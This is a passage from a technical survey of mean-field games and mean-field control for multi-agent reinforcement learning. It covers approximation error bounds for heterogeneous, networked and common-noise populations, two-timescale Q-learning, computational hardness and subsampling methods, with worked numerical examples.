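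Near the 50% equilibrium, every extra 1% who leave lead another 2% to leave. In a finite game the personal limits are random, and there may be no number of leavers near 50% that is exactly consistent with them. Under a Poisson approximation for large N, the probability that such an equilibrium exists is below 14%. The equilibria at 10% and 90% avoid this problem because small changes in the number of leavers there lead nobody else to leave. More generally, Nutz and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is a limit of finite-game equilibria if responses dampen small changes around it. An equilibrium where responses amplify changes strongly enough is not such a limit, although it can appear with limited probability as part of a random limit.

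### Learning agents with memory

For selfish learning agents, an MFG is a reliable model only if the agents cannot or do not respond to one agent's deviation. Policies that depend only on time and the agent's own state meet this condition. Policies that react smoothly to the distribution usually meet it too over a fixed horizon, since one agent changes the distribution by only about 1/N. But if agents use the game's history as an input, can tell who did what, and interact for a long time, the finite game may have equilibria that the MFG rules out, however large the population is. The existence of such equilibria does not mean that training will find them.

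Mean-field exploitability can also give the wrong answer for such agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is 1 per round, the difference between the 3 that a defector would receive if nobody reacted and the cooperators' reward of 2. If the agents would punish a defector and γ is at least 1/2, the actual exploitability is zero. Measuring it correctly requires training the deviator against the other agents' real policies, including their memory. A simpler preliminary check is to force one agent to deviate in simulations with increasing N and measure how much the others change their behaviour. If their total response does not fade as N grows, the agents are not playing the mean-field game.

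## Populations with different types, networks, dominant agents or shared shocks

The error bounds so far assume that agents are interchangeable, that each has a negligible effect on the rest, that their random shocks are independent and that rewards are continuous. If one of these assumptions fails, adding agents may not reduce the error, and the mean-field model has to change.

### Different types of agents

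A ride-hailing fleet may contain cars and vans that have different rewards and move differently. A single distribution then records how many vehicles are in a district but omits an important detail, how many of them are vans. In an MFG, cars and vans also have different best responses to the same flow, so no single policy can be an equilibrium for both.

Both approaches handle a population with K types by keeping one distribution and one policy for each type. In MFC, the state of the lifted process becomes the list of K distributions. In an MFG, each type's policy must be a best response to all K distribution flows, and together the policies must reproduce those flows.

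Mondal and colleagues prove error bounds for MFC with K classes, where class k has N_k agents and the whole population has N. The bound depends on what the agents respond to. Apart from constants and the usual factor √|S| + √|A|, it is

- Σ_k 1/√N_k if rewards and transitions depend on each class's own distribution, such as the fraction of all vans that are in a district
- (1/N) Σ_k √N_k if they depend on each class's share of the whole population, such as vans in a district as a fraction of all vehicles.

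Suppose the fleet has 9,975 electric cars and 25 vans that recharge them. If a car's waiting time depends on the fraction of the vans that are nearby, the first bound applies:

1/√9,975 + 1/√25 = 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21

The vans account for 95% of this sum, and adding a million cars would only reduce it to 0.20. If each van is nearby with probability 1/2, the fraction of vans nearby really does vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

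The second bound is only 0.0105 for the same fleet, but it assumes that the vans' influence is proportional to their numbers. Half of the vans make up 0.125% of the fleet. For such a small share to have the same effect on waiting times, the Lipschitz constant for the vans' share must be 400 times as large, which cancels the advantage. When a rare type does something no other type can, it is safer to keep the actual number of vans in each district in the model and use a mean field only for the cars.

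Splitting a population into too many types makes the mean-field approximation fail. Suppose 10,000 agents each go left or right, and each agent's loss is the distance between one half and the share of its own type that goes left. Under MFC, each agent flips a fair coin, and the predicted loss is zero regardless of the number of types.

| Agents per class | Number of classes | Actual average loss | Σ_k 1/√N_k |
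|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.08 | 80 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |

When each class has only one agent, there is no averaging within a class. The model treats the class as split evenly between left and right, but its one agent is on one side or the other. The bound grows much faster than the loss because it allows for every agent responding to every class at once.

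The condition on the discount factor also becomes stricter. With γ = 0.9 and policies that ignore the distribution, the bound for a single class requires the Lipschitz constant of the transitions to be below 0.056. If agents respond separately to the distributions of ten classes, the limit falls to 0.0056.

Dividing a population into many small types harms the approximation less when agents respond only to totals. If 10,000 drivers with 10,000 different sets of preferences choose their roads independently, the share on each road has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. But the model then needs a separate policy for each driver, so it no longer simplifies the problem.

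### Grouping similar agents in a game

Real agents rarely fall into a few exact types. Firms in the same industry, for instance, have slightly different costs. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, divide such a population into groups, solve an MFG with one typical agent per group, and give every agent its group's policy. They bound the average exploitability in the original game by the sum of two errors and any exploitability the policies have in the MFG.

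The first error comes from the finite size of the groups. It has the same form as above, (1/N) Σ_k √N_k, when there are finitely many states and actions and agents respond to the population as a whole. The second error measures how far the agents' actual rewards and transitions are from those of their group. Using more groups raises the first error and lowers the second.

Cont and Hu work this out for firms that make the same product but pay one of two prices, c₁ or c₂, for raw material. A share α of the firms pays c₁. If the model puts all firms in one group with an average price, the second error is proportional to √(α(1 − α)) |c₁ − c₂| and does not shrink as N grows. Using two groups removes this error but multiplies the bound on the first error by √α + √(1 − α), which is at most 1.41. Two groups therefore give a better bound once N exceeds a constant divided by α(1 − α)(c₁ − c₂)². Halving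 the price difference quadruples this threshold. The threshold is also about 25 times as high when 1% of the firms pay the second price as when half of them do.

When costs vary continuously, the number of groups can be chosen by balancing the two errors. Suppose one cost parameter is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent's state and action together have three dimensions. With N agents in K groups, the first error is of order (K/N)^(1/3) and the second is of order 1/K, so they balance when K is about N^(1/4). That means 10 groups for 10,000 agents and 32 for a million, with total errors of about 0.10 and 0.03 before constants. Cont and Hu present this as a scaling estimate, and this choice of K minimises the bound on exploitability rather than exploitability itself.

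Average exploitability can be small even when every agent in a small group could gain by deviating. If each of the 25 vans could gain 1 and no car could gain anything, the average would be only 0.0025. For transitions, the bound uses the agent whose transitions differ most from its group's, so a single vehicle that moves very unusually can make the whole bound useless.

### Agents that respond to their neighbours

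Agents can have identical rewards and still respond to different agents. Suppose 10,000 agents form 5,000 pairs, and each agent goes left or right and loses 1 if it goes the same way as its partner. The population distribution does not show which agents are paired, so under MFC every agent flips a coin and the average loss is 0.5. A team that knows the pairs can send one member of each pair left and the other right, which reduces the loss to zero. The optimality gap is 0.5 however many pairs there are.

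For selfish agents, flipping a coin is an exact Nash equilibrium here, because both directions are equally good against a partner who flips a coin. Sending the partners in opposite directions is a better Nash equilibrium, but the MFG leaves it out.

*Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* identifies a case in which MFC still works. Let W(i, j) be the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights that each agent gives add up to 1, and so do the weights that it receives from all agents. The reward must also have the form

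(a term for the agent's own state and action) + Σ_j W(i, j) × (a term for agent j's state and action)

In the average over all agents i, each agent j's term has a total weight of 1, so the network's effect cancels and the average reward depends only on the population distribution. The resulting error bound is of order (√|S| + √|A|)/√N, the same order as for a population without a network.

This form excludes crowding, and also the example with pairs, because in both cases a neighbour's effect depends on where the agent itself is.

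The theorem as stated also lets transitions and policies depend on the neighbours, but its proof replaces the neighbours' distribution with that of the whole population. The result can fail when transitions depend on neighbours. Suppose each agent gives all its weight to itself, which the assumptions allow, and is in state 1 tomorrow with probability 0.4m(1 − m), where m is the share in state 1 today among the agents it responds to. If half the population starts in state 1, MFC predicts that 10% will be there tomorrow. Nobody will be, because each agent responds only to itself and so m is 0 or 1. The theorem's conditions hold at γ = 0.5, yet the error does not shrink as N grows. The proof is sound if only the rewards depend on neighbours.

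The same paper tests MFC on firms that invest in product quality on a ten-point scale and compete with five neighbours each. The percentage error fell as the number of firms grew, even when the reward contained the neighbours' average quality raised to the power 1.1 or 1.2, which the theorem does not cover. But the experiment provides little evidence about strongly curved rewards, because these powers are nearly linear. If qualities were independent and spread evenly over the scale, having only five neighbours would change that term by less than 1% on average.

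### Dense and sparse networks

Graphon models describe large networks in which agents respond to many neighbours. Each agent has a label u between 0 and 1, and the graphon G(u, v) gives the strength of the link between agents with labels u and v. The graphon is the limit of a sequence of dense graphs, in which the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population size N. For example, if G(u, v) = uv is the probability of a link, an agent with label 0.5 in a population of 10,000 has about 2,500 neighbours. If each neighbour independently goes left with probability 0.5, the share that goes left has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

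Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, study games in which agent i responds to

Z_i = (1/N) Σ_j ζ_ij φ(s_j, a_j)

Here ζ_ij is the strength of the link, and φ measures the influence of another agent's state and action. In the limit, the sum becomes an integral over all labels v, weighted by G(u, v). Agents with different labels can face different values of Z, so each label has its own policy and its own distribution. In equilibrium, almost every label's policy is a best response to the path of Z its agents face, and the policies together produce those paths.

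Amini and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, such an equilibrium is nearly a Nash equilibrium for most agents in a large finite network. For any ε and p above zero, once the number of agents N is large enough, at least a share 1 − p of them can gain no more than ε by deviating. With p = 1% and 10,000 agents, up to 100 agents could still gain more. The network must converge to a continuous graphon, but a few agents can still have quite unusual neighbours, which explains the exceptions. The result does not specify how large N has to be.

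A planner can use the same limit by choosing the policies for all labels together. However, a separate distribution for every label is too much to compute, so in practice the planner has to group the labels and again faces the trade-off between a few coarse groups and many small ones.

Sparse graphs do not fit this limit. If every agent has five neighbours regardless of N, the factor 1/N in Z sends their total influence to zero as N grows. The graphon is then zero everywhere, so agents in the limit model do not interact.

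Dividing by the number of neighbours instead of N restores the interaction, but five neighbours are too few for their random choices to average out. If each chooses left or right by a fair coin flip, the share that goes left has a standard deviation of 0.22, and all five go the same way one time in 16. Suppose an agent's loss is the squared difference between this share and one half. Its average loss is 1/20 = 0.05 in a population of any size, while the mean-field model predicts zero. With 100 neighbours, the average loss would be 0.0025.

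Sparse networks create a further problem when agents are selfish. An agent makes up a fifth of each neighbour's surroundings, so its neighbours may react strongly if it deviates. The MFG assumes no such reaction. Amini and colleagues cite work on sparser graphon games, but averaging over neighbours can work only if the number of neighbours per agent keeps growing with N, even if more slowly than N.

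### One dominant agent

A central bank, a large power company or a toll operator can affect everybody at once, and its influence does not shrink as the number of small agents grows. *Major-Minor LQ Mean Field Games with Erroneous Initial Information* (2026) contains a linear model that shows the consequence. Let X⁰ be the state of the dominant agent, called the major agent, and let z be the average state of the N small ones, called minor agents. Minor agent i's state X^i changes according to

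dX^i = (A X^i + G X⁰ + F z + B u^i) dt + D dW^i

where u^i is its control, W^i is its own noise, and A, G, F, B and D are constants. Averaging over all minor agents gives

dz = ((A + F) z + G X⁰ + B ū) dt + D × (average of the dW^i)

where ū is the average control. With 10,000 agents, the averaged noise is only 1% as large as one agent's noise. But X⁰ has noise of its own, which enters through G at full strength for every N. The average state z therefore remains random even in the limit.

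A single flow of distributions fixed in advance is then wrong for both MFC and MFGs. Major-minor models instead use the distribution of the minor agents conditional on the major agent's history. In the linear model, a minor agent observes its own state, the major agent's state and the initial average. If it also knows the others' policy, it can use the equation for z to update that average over time without observing the other minor agents. The paper addresses the problem that an error in the initial average carries over to later estimates.

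*Local well-posedness of general mean field game master equations* (2026) defines an equilibrium of such a game by three conditions. The major agent's control must be optimal given the conditional distribution. A minor agent's control must be optimal given that distribution and the major agent's control. The conditional distribution must be the one these controls produce. *An Extension of Major-Minor Mean Field Game Theory* (2026) has a similar three-part structure and also lets agents respond to the distribution of the others' controls.

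It matters whether the major agent anticipates the population's response. *Complex Markets and Mean Field Games* (2026) models a dominating player who faces many traders and must account for how their equilibrium depends on its strategy. The paper still distinguishes this model from a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy first.

In the earlier two-road example, suppose an operator sets a toll τ of up to 1 on road B to maximise its revenue. Drivers compare x + τ with the travel time of 1 on road A, so a share x = 1 − τ takes B. An operator that expects this response maximises τ(1 − τ), so it sets the toll at 0.5 and earns 0.25 per driver. An operator that treated x as fixed, as one driver among thousands safely can, would keep raising the toll until it reached 1 and nobody used the road.

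Given the major agent's path, the minor agents' noise still averages out, so the remaining sampling error in the linear model is again of order 1/√N. In MFC, the planner adds the major agent's state to the lifted process and takes an expectation over the major agent's noise.

### Shocks that hit everyone

Common noise has the same effect without a dominant agent. Suppose each person stays at home with probability 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it is dry, and it rains on half of all days. In a large population, the share at home is close to 0.8 on rainy days and 0.2 on dry days. A model that averaged over the weather as well as the people would predict 0.5, which almost never happens. The mean field can therefore be random under common noise, as Carmona and Laurière note.

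Policies have to respond to the shock or to the distribution it produces. In the two-road example, suppose road A takes 0.5 units of time on dry days and 1.5 on rainy days, and dry and rainy days are equally likely. Road B still takes x. If c is the travel time on A, the planner minimises c(1 − x) + x², so it sends a share c/2 of drivers to B.

| Policy | Share on B, dry | Share on B, rainy | Average cost |
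|---|---|---|---|
| MFC, responds to weather | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |
| MFC, ignores weather | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MFG, responds to weather | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MFG, ignores weather | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the planner ignores the weather, average travel time in the infinite population rises by 0.0625 per driver, and adding drivers to a finite team does not remove this loss. A takes 1 on average, so selfish drivers without weather information all use B. A driver who could see the weather would switch to A on dry days and shorten the trip by 0.5. Averaged over dry and wet days, the policy's exploitability is 0.25 for every N, although this policy was an exact Nash equilibrium when A always took 1.

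Over several periods, the distribution depends on all the shocks so far. With two possible shocks per period, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible flows after 20 periods. An agent whose plan depends only on time and its own state can't respond to which of these flows occurs. Adding the current distribution and the current shock to the policy's inputs makes this possible, and if shocks are independent over time, the policy doesn't need the earlier shocks as inputs.

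Given the sequence of common shocks, the agents' individual shocks are still independent, so the law of large numbers still applies. Motte and Pham's convergence rate for MFC, described earlier, covers this case. The 1/√N scaling can therefore hold under common noise, but it now describes the distance from a random flow that depends on the common shocks.

### Rewards that jump

In the earlier emissions example, each firm emits 11 tons unless it cuts back, and pays 2 for every ton above a cap of 10 if average emissions also exceed the cap. The planner has every firm cut one ton, at a cost of 0.5, and the MFG has no equilibrium.

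If each firm's emissions also include independent noise with a standard deviation of one ton, the planner's solution stays the same and there is still no equilibrium. In the mean field, average emissions under the planner's policy are exactly 10, so there is no penalty. With N firms, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√N tons and exceeds 10 half the time. When it does, a firm pays about 0.80 on average. Adding firms makes the excess smaller but no less frequent, and even a tiny excess changes the cost by a fixed amount.

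Firms can avoid most of this loss by each cutting an extra 3/√N tons. This safety margin keeps the average under the cap 99.9% of the time. The last column below gives the resulting cost.

| Number of firms | Cost predicted by MFC | Actual cost of the MFC policy | Actual cost with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

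The lowest cost a finite team can achieve thus converges to the cost MFC predicts, but its cost under the MFC policy stays about 0.40 higher.

For selfish firms, sampling noise can create an equilibrium that the MFG lacks. In the mean field, firms know whether the penalty will apply, but in a finite game they can face a probability between 0 and 1. A rough calculation for 10,000 firms gives an equilibrium in which each firm cuts about 0.98 tons. Expected average emissions are then 10.02, and the penalty applies about 97% of the time. The average cost is 1.27, more than twice what the team pays with a safety margin.

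Phasing in the penalty also repairs the MFG. Suppose the penalty rises linearly from zero to its full rate as average emissions go from 10 to 10.1 tons. An equilibrium now exists, in which each firm cuts 0.91 tons and pays about 86% of the full rate. How well this equilibrium predicts a finite game depends on how wide the phase-in range is compared with the random variation in average emissions. With 10,000 firms, average emissions have a standard deviation of 0.01 tons, a tenth of the range, so the rate stays fairly close to its predicted value. With 100 firms, the standard deviation is 0.1 tons, as wide as the range, and the penalty still switches by chance between almost nothing and its full rate.

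## Which of the two answers a learning algorithm reaches

Two programs can train on the same simulator with the same rewards and still reach different answers, because they update their policies differently. In the earlier linear-quadratic example, all agents start at 1. An agent that stops at x pays (x − 1)²/2 for its effort and another (x + m)²/2, where m is the population's mean final position. A program can score a stopping point in two ways:

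| Stopping point | Cost to one agent if the others stop at 1/3 | Cost to each agent if all stop there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 | 0.462 | **0.400** |
| 1/3 | **0.444** | 0.444 |
| 0.4 | 0.449 | 0.500 |

A learning algorithm converges to 1/3, the MFG answer, if it holds the population fixed while improving the policy, and to 0.2, the MFC answer, if it recomputes the population for each candidate policy.

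### Two learning rates

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, add a running estimate μ of the population distribution, with its own learning rate. A step works as follows:

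1. The learner, in state s, takes the action a with the highest Q(s, a), or occasionally a random one.
2. It receives a reward and a next state s′, both of which depend on μ.
3. It moves μ a fraction ρ_μ of the way towards a distribution with all its weight on s′.
4. It moves Q(s, a) a fraction ρ_Q of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest value in s′.

The learner estimates the population distribution μ from the states it visits. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) points out that the environment therefore never has to output μ, and that a single agent can learn the solution.

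Averaged over the randomness, the two updates are

μ ← μ + ρ_μ [ Γ(μ, π_Q) − μ ]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ρ_Q [ r(s, a, μ) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, μ) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where π_Q is the policy that the table currently recommends.

If ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, the table becomes accurate for the current μ before μ changes much, so π_Q is close to a best response. μ then moves slowly towards the distribution that this best response produces. In the example, the best response to m is (1 − m)/2. If m starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards the best response at each step, it reaches 0.36 after 20 steps and converges to 1/3.

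If ρ_μ is much larger, the distribution settles before the table changes much. The learner then evaluates a policy by the rewards it earns after the population has responded, as a planner would, and approaches the MFC solution.

The second case needs more than a change in learning rates. *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023) clarifies that, for MFC, the algorithm has to update a separate distribution for each state-action pair. The averaged updates above come to rest only when π_Q is a best response to μ and also reproduces μ. These are the two conditions for a stationary mean-field equilibrium, and neither involves the learning rates, so changing the rates does not change where the updates can come to rest. With a separate distribution for each pair, the learner can compare what happens when the whole population takes one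 action or another, as in the last column of the table.

A table with one entry per state and action is still limited for MFC because it compares only deterministic rules. If road A takes 0.9 units of time in the two-road example, the table has an entry of 0.9 for "everyone takes A" and 1 for "everyone takes B". The planner's best policy sends 45% of the drivers to B, for an average time of about 0.70 units, but the table has no entry for that policy. To find it, the learner has to treat the probabilities themselves as actions.

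### When the two rates lead to convergence

The 2023 convergence proof uses a theorem by Vivek Borkar from 1997 on processes with two learning rates. In its standard form, the theorem has three main requirements:

- Each learning rate has an infinite sum, so that the learner can reach the solution from any starting point, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out.
- The ratio of the slower rate to the faster one goes to zero.
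- The fast quantity settles at a single point when the slow one is held fixed, and the slow quantity then also settles.

For example, the rates 1/n^0.6 and 1/n^0.9 satisfy the first two requirements. After a million updates, the second rate is about 1.6% of the first. Using 1/n^0.9 for μ and 1/n^0.6 for Q gives the MFG version, and swapping them gives the MFC version.

The third requirement can fail for a policy that always picks the best action, because a tiny change in Q can switch everybody from one action to another. The 2023 paper therefore smooths the policy with a soft-min, which gives every action some probability that falls gradually as the action's cost rises. It also gives an example that meets its assumptions for both problems, so the ratio of the learning rates determines which solution the algorithm reaches. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field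 solutions?* (2024) analyses both outcomes in a single framework.

Angiuli and colleagues tested the original algorithm on a benchmark problem, comparing learning rates and examining the learned controls and the long-run distribution. The 2021 paper extended the method to finite horizons and to rewards that depend on the distribution of actions. It applied the method to an accumulation problem and to traders who execute large orders.

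### What common training set-ups optimise

Many multi-agent programs use policy gradients instead of Q-tables. They run the current policy, then make an action more likely if the reward that followed it was better than expected. The result depends on whose reward they use. The following table is inferred from the gradient formulas for large populations. Following a gradient does not guarantee convergence.

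| Set-up | What the gradient measures | Problem it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies, individual rewards | One agent's effect on its own reward | MFG |
| One shared policy, average reward | The effect on everybody when all agents change | MFC |
| One shared policy, individual rewards | One agent's effect on its own reward, averaged over agents | MFG |

In the last set-up, the program credits each agent's action only with that agent's own reward, so the update leaves out the action's effect on the other agents. This set-up is therefore not MFC, even though all agents share the same policy and always change together. Using the average reward instead adds the missing effect to the update as the externality term.

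The same trips can lead to policy updates in opposite directions, depending on whether the algorithm trains on individual travel times or on their average. Suppose that 100 drivers share a policy that takes road B with probability 0.6, and road A again takes 1 unit of time. If one driver alone raises this probability, that driver's expected travel time falls at a rate of about 0.40, so training on individual times pushes the policy towards B. If all drivers raise it, the average time increases at a rate of about 0.20, so training on the average pushes the policy away from B.

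Individual rewards give a much less noisy gradient than the average reward. With the expected cost subtracted from each observed cost, the standard error from one round of 100 trips is about 0.07 for individual times and 0.32 for the average. The average needs about 100 rounds to match the relative accuracy that individual times give in one. An engineer might switch to individual rewards to speed up training and unintentionally replace MFC with an MFG. Adding the externality term to each driver's cost, like the toll of x described earlier, would keep the planner's objective and give each driver a separate signal, but the program then needs the value of that term or an estimate of it.

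Carmona and Laurière use another method for MFC. They add a small random change to the shared policy's parameters, let all N agents use the changed policy, and measure the average cost. They repeat this with many random changes to estimate the gradient. If they changed the policy of only one agent and measured only that agent's cost, the same method would estimate the MFG gradient instead.

Separate learners also face a changing environment, because each treats the others as part of its environment while they are learning too. Carmona and Laurière describe this approach as simple but unreliable when agents interact strongly. In theory it may converge to an equilibrium, but in practice the agents keep adjusting to each other's latest policies.

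### Mean-field Q-learning

The best-known method with "mean field" in its name solves neither an MFG nor an MFC problem. Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each agent learns a table or neural network Q(s, a, ā), where s is the state it observes, a is its own action and ā is the average of its neighbours' actions. If the actions are left and right, ā is the share of neighbours that go right. With 100 neighbours, there are 2^100 possible combinations of their actions but only 101 possible values of ā.

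An agent observes ā, chooses an action with a probability that increases with the action's estimated value, and updates that estimate using its own reward and the expected value of the next state. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) describes the idea as replacing all the other agents with a single "mean agent".

The method keeps a finite number of agents and uses the average to simplify each agent's value function. Each agent compares only its own actions, given its neighbours' current average, unlike the planner in MFC. The method therefore aims at a Nash equilibrium of the finite game and resembles an MFG more than MFC, although it has no flow of state distributions to reproduce.

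Sharing a reward does not turn independent learning into MFC. In the earlier team example, when all agents go left, one agent that switches to the right barely improves the team's result. Each learner has to detect this small improvement on its own, while a planner can test a policy that sends half the agents right.

### How hard the two problems are

MFC is a single decision process whose states are distributions. To make Q-learning possible, Carmona and Laurière restrict the distributions and policies to a finite grid. The learner picks a distribution and a policy from the grid, observes the average cost and the next distribution, rounds that distribution to the nearest grid point, and updates one table entry.

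In the cybersecurity model, a distribution consists of four shares and a policy of four probabilities. The table grows quickly as the grid becomes finer:

| Grid spacing | Distributions | Policies | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 286 | 14,641 | 4.2 million |
| 1% | 176,851 | 104 million | 18 trillion |

Carmona and Laurière prove that the error remaining after enough updates is proportional to the grid spacing if costs, dynamics and the value function are Lipschitz and the learner keeps revisiting every entry. But the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of individual states, so for larger problems they use neural networks, which lack the same guarantee.

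For MFGs, Yardim, Goldman and He prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when rewards and transitions are only known to be Lipschitz. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but finding it may take very long. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the path cannot go on forever or return to its start, but it may be exponentially many steps away.

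"Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class, which includes finding Nash equilibria of two-player games. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and computer scientists generally conjecture that none exists. Because the result concerns the worst case, many individual MFGs can still be easy to solve.

Finding a mean-field equilibrium is difficult even in a one-period game with no dynamics. Suppose that each agent picks one of many actions, meets a random other agent, and earns a reward that depends on both actions. A mean-field equilibrium is then exactly a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which both players use the same policy, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

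MFC is not always easier. Suppose that, in the same example, two agents earn 1 each if their actions are different and compatible, and nothing otherwise. The planner does best by spreading the agents evenly over the largest set of mutually compatible actions, which gives an average reward of 1 − 1/w if the set has w actions. Finding that set is the maximum clique problem, which is NP-hard. An equilibrium is easy to find by choosing actions one at a time, each compatible with all those already chosen, until no other action fits, and then spreading the agents evenly over them. No agent can gain by switching, but a much larger compatible set may exist.

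### Contraction, monotonicity and regularisation

Theorems about fast learning in MFGs usually make further assumptions that exclude the hard cases. The simplest is contraction, which means that computing a best response and then its distribution always brings two different starting distributions closer together. If each round halves the distance, 20 rounds reduce the error by a factor of about a million. Contraction also makes the equilibrium unique.

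Games with finitely many actions rarely have this property, because best responses jump from one action to another. In the earlier server example, server A has a delay of x, the share of jobs it receives, and server B has a delay of 1.5 − x. If x is below 0.75, all users prefer A, and x becomes 1. They then all prefer B, and x becomes 0. Repeated best responses keep switching x between 0 and 1 and never reach the equilibrium at 0.75.

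This game is monotone because crowding makes each server less attractive, so averaging solves the problem. If the users respond in round n to the average of all earlier rounds, each new round moves this average by at most 1/n. The average therefore crosses 0.75 in smaller and smaller steps and converges. The slow updates of μ in two-timescale Q-learning have a similar effect.

Regularisation instead changes the rewards, usually by adding τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The best response then chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), which varies smoothly with Q. A large enough τ can make the best-response map a contraction, but the result is an equilibrium of the modified game.

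For the two servers, the regularised equilibrium is the solution of

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5 − 2x)/τ))

| τ | Share on server A | Exploitability in the original game | Do repeated best responses converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.139 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.095 | Yes, slowly |
| 0.1 | 0.706 | 0.026 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.003 | No |

The bonus pushes the users towards an even split, and this bias shrinks as τ does. In general, the bonus adds at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) to exploitability, because an agent gives up no more reward to act more randomly than the largest total bonus it could receive. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 1.4, while total rewards can reach 100 if each reward is between 0 and 1. Programs often start with a large τ for stability and then reduce it, or combine a small τ with averaging.

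At τ = 0.5, the share on A happens to be almost exactly the planner's 0.625, so the average delay is nearly the lowest possible. The algorithm does not account for one user's effect on another, however, so a good average reward does not prove that a program has solved MFC.

The soft-min in the two-timescale proof can cause a similar bias. Unless the algorithm gradually removes the smoothing, it converges only to an approximation of either solution.

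### Learning from a sample of the agents

Even when agents are interchangeable, a table that covers all N of them can be far too large, so Anand, Karmarkar and Qu's 2024 method, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, learns from only k of them. In its setting, a central agent, such as a dispatcher, interacts with N local agents, such as robots. The team's reward is the dispatcher's term plus the average of the robots' individual terms. Robots affect each other only through the dispatcher.

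The method first solves the problem for a team of only k robots. When the full team acts, the dispatcher samples k robots each period and takes the best action for that sample. Each robot also samples k − 1 others and carries out its own part of the resulting plan.

Anand and colleagues prove that the optimality gap is of order 1/√k, apart from logarithmic factors, so accuracy depends on the sample size k and hardly on the population size N. The table grows like k^(|S||A|) instead of N^(|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions each robot has. If k is of order log N, the running time grows only like a power of log N, but the gap shrinks very slowly as N increases. With k = ln N, 1/√k is 0.38 for a thousand robots and 0.27 for a million.

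The experiments used 8 agents in two tasks and 50 in a larger version of one of them. Rewards rose with the sample size k, and in a task where robots explore a restricted area, samples of fewer than 8 agents did only slightly worse than all 8. Populations this small allow a comparison with the full problem, but they do not test the method on populations large enough to need it.

### Equilibria in a team with limited information

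*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies the same kind of team with less information. The dispatcher sees only k robots in each period, and a robot sees only its own state and the dispatcher's. They all still aim to maximize the same total reward, but the best policy with full information generally depends on every robot's state, so they can't carry it out.

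Anand and Karmarkar therefore look for a Nash equilibrium between two policies, one for the dispatcher and one shared by all robots. Their algorithm, ALTERNATING-MARL, holds the robots' policy fixed while it improves the dispatcher's, then does the reverse. It accepts a new policy only if the estimated team reward rises by more than a set tolerance, and it stops when a proposed change makes too little difference. Because both sides have the same objective, any actual improvement for one also improves the team's reward, so the algorithm can't cycle back to earlier policies.

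Even with limited information, some pair of policies is the best, or arbitrarily close to it, among those that the team can carry out. The team may still settle for an equilibrium, because that is all alternating improvement can guarantee. Suppose the team earns 1 if the dispatcher and the robots all choose zone 1, 2 if they all choose zone 2, and nothing otherwise. If they start in zone 1, neither side can improve the result by moving alone, so the team stays there and earns half the possible reward. Person-by-person optimality has the same weakness, though here all the robots can change their policy together.

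With high probability, the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with an error of order 1/√k, again apart from logarithmic factors. In the version that counts how many sampled robots are in each state, the bound on the number of samples grows as k^(2|S|+4.5). With five states, doubling k multiplies this bound by about 23,000 but reduces the error bound by only 29%. The error bound also has large constants. For the paper's warehouse experiment with k = 35, it is about 90 times the largest possible total reward, so the evidence that the method works at this size comes from the simulations.

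In that experiment, a dispatcher chooses which of five zones gets priority for resources such as charging stations, and 1,000 robots decide whether to move between zones. Anand and Karmarkar tried samples of 1 to 50 robots, with 15 independent runs for each size. Rewards generally rose with the sample size k, as did running time. In one comparison, a dispatcher that sampled 35 robots chose the most crowded zone more than twice as often as one that sampled a single robot.

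A second experiment used neural networks and 500 robots on a line, initially split 55% to 45% between two clusters. Rewards rose with k, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A simple calculation partly explains this. If the dispatcher only had to tell which cluster was larger, it would be right 55% of the time after sampling one robot, about 73% after sampling 35 and about 83% after sampling 75.

The two experiments measure reward but not exploitability, so they do not show how close the policies are to an equilibrium. The second experiment also departs from the theorem in how it trains the robots' policy. One robot learns from its own reward while the others keep the current policy, and then all robots adopt the result. By the argument above, this update leaves out a robot's effect on the other robots, including its effect through the dispatcher.

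### Mean-field, estimation and optimisation error

A learned MFC policy can fall short of the best N-agent policy for three reasons:

- **Mean-field error** comes from solving the problem for an infinite population. It remains even if learning is perfect.
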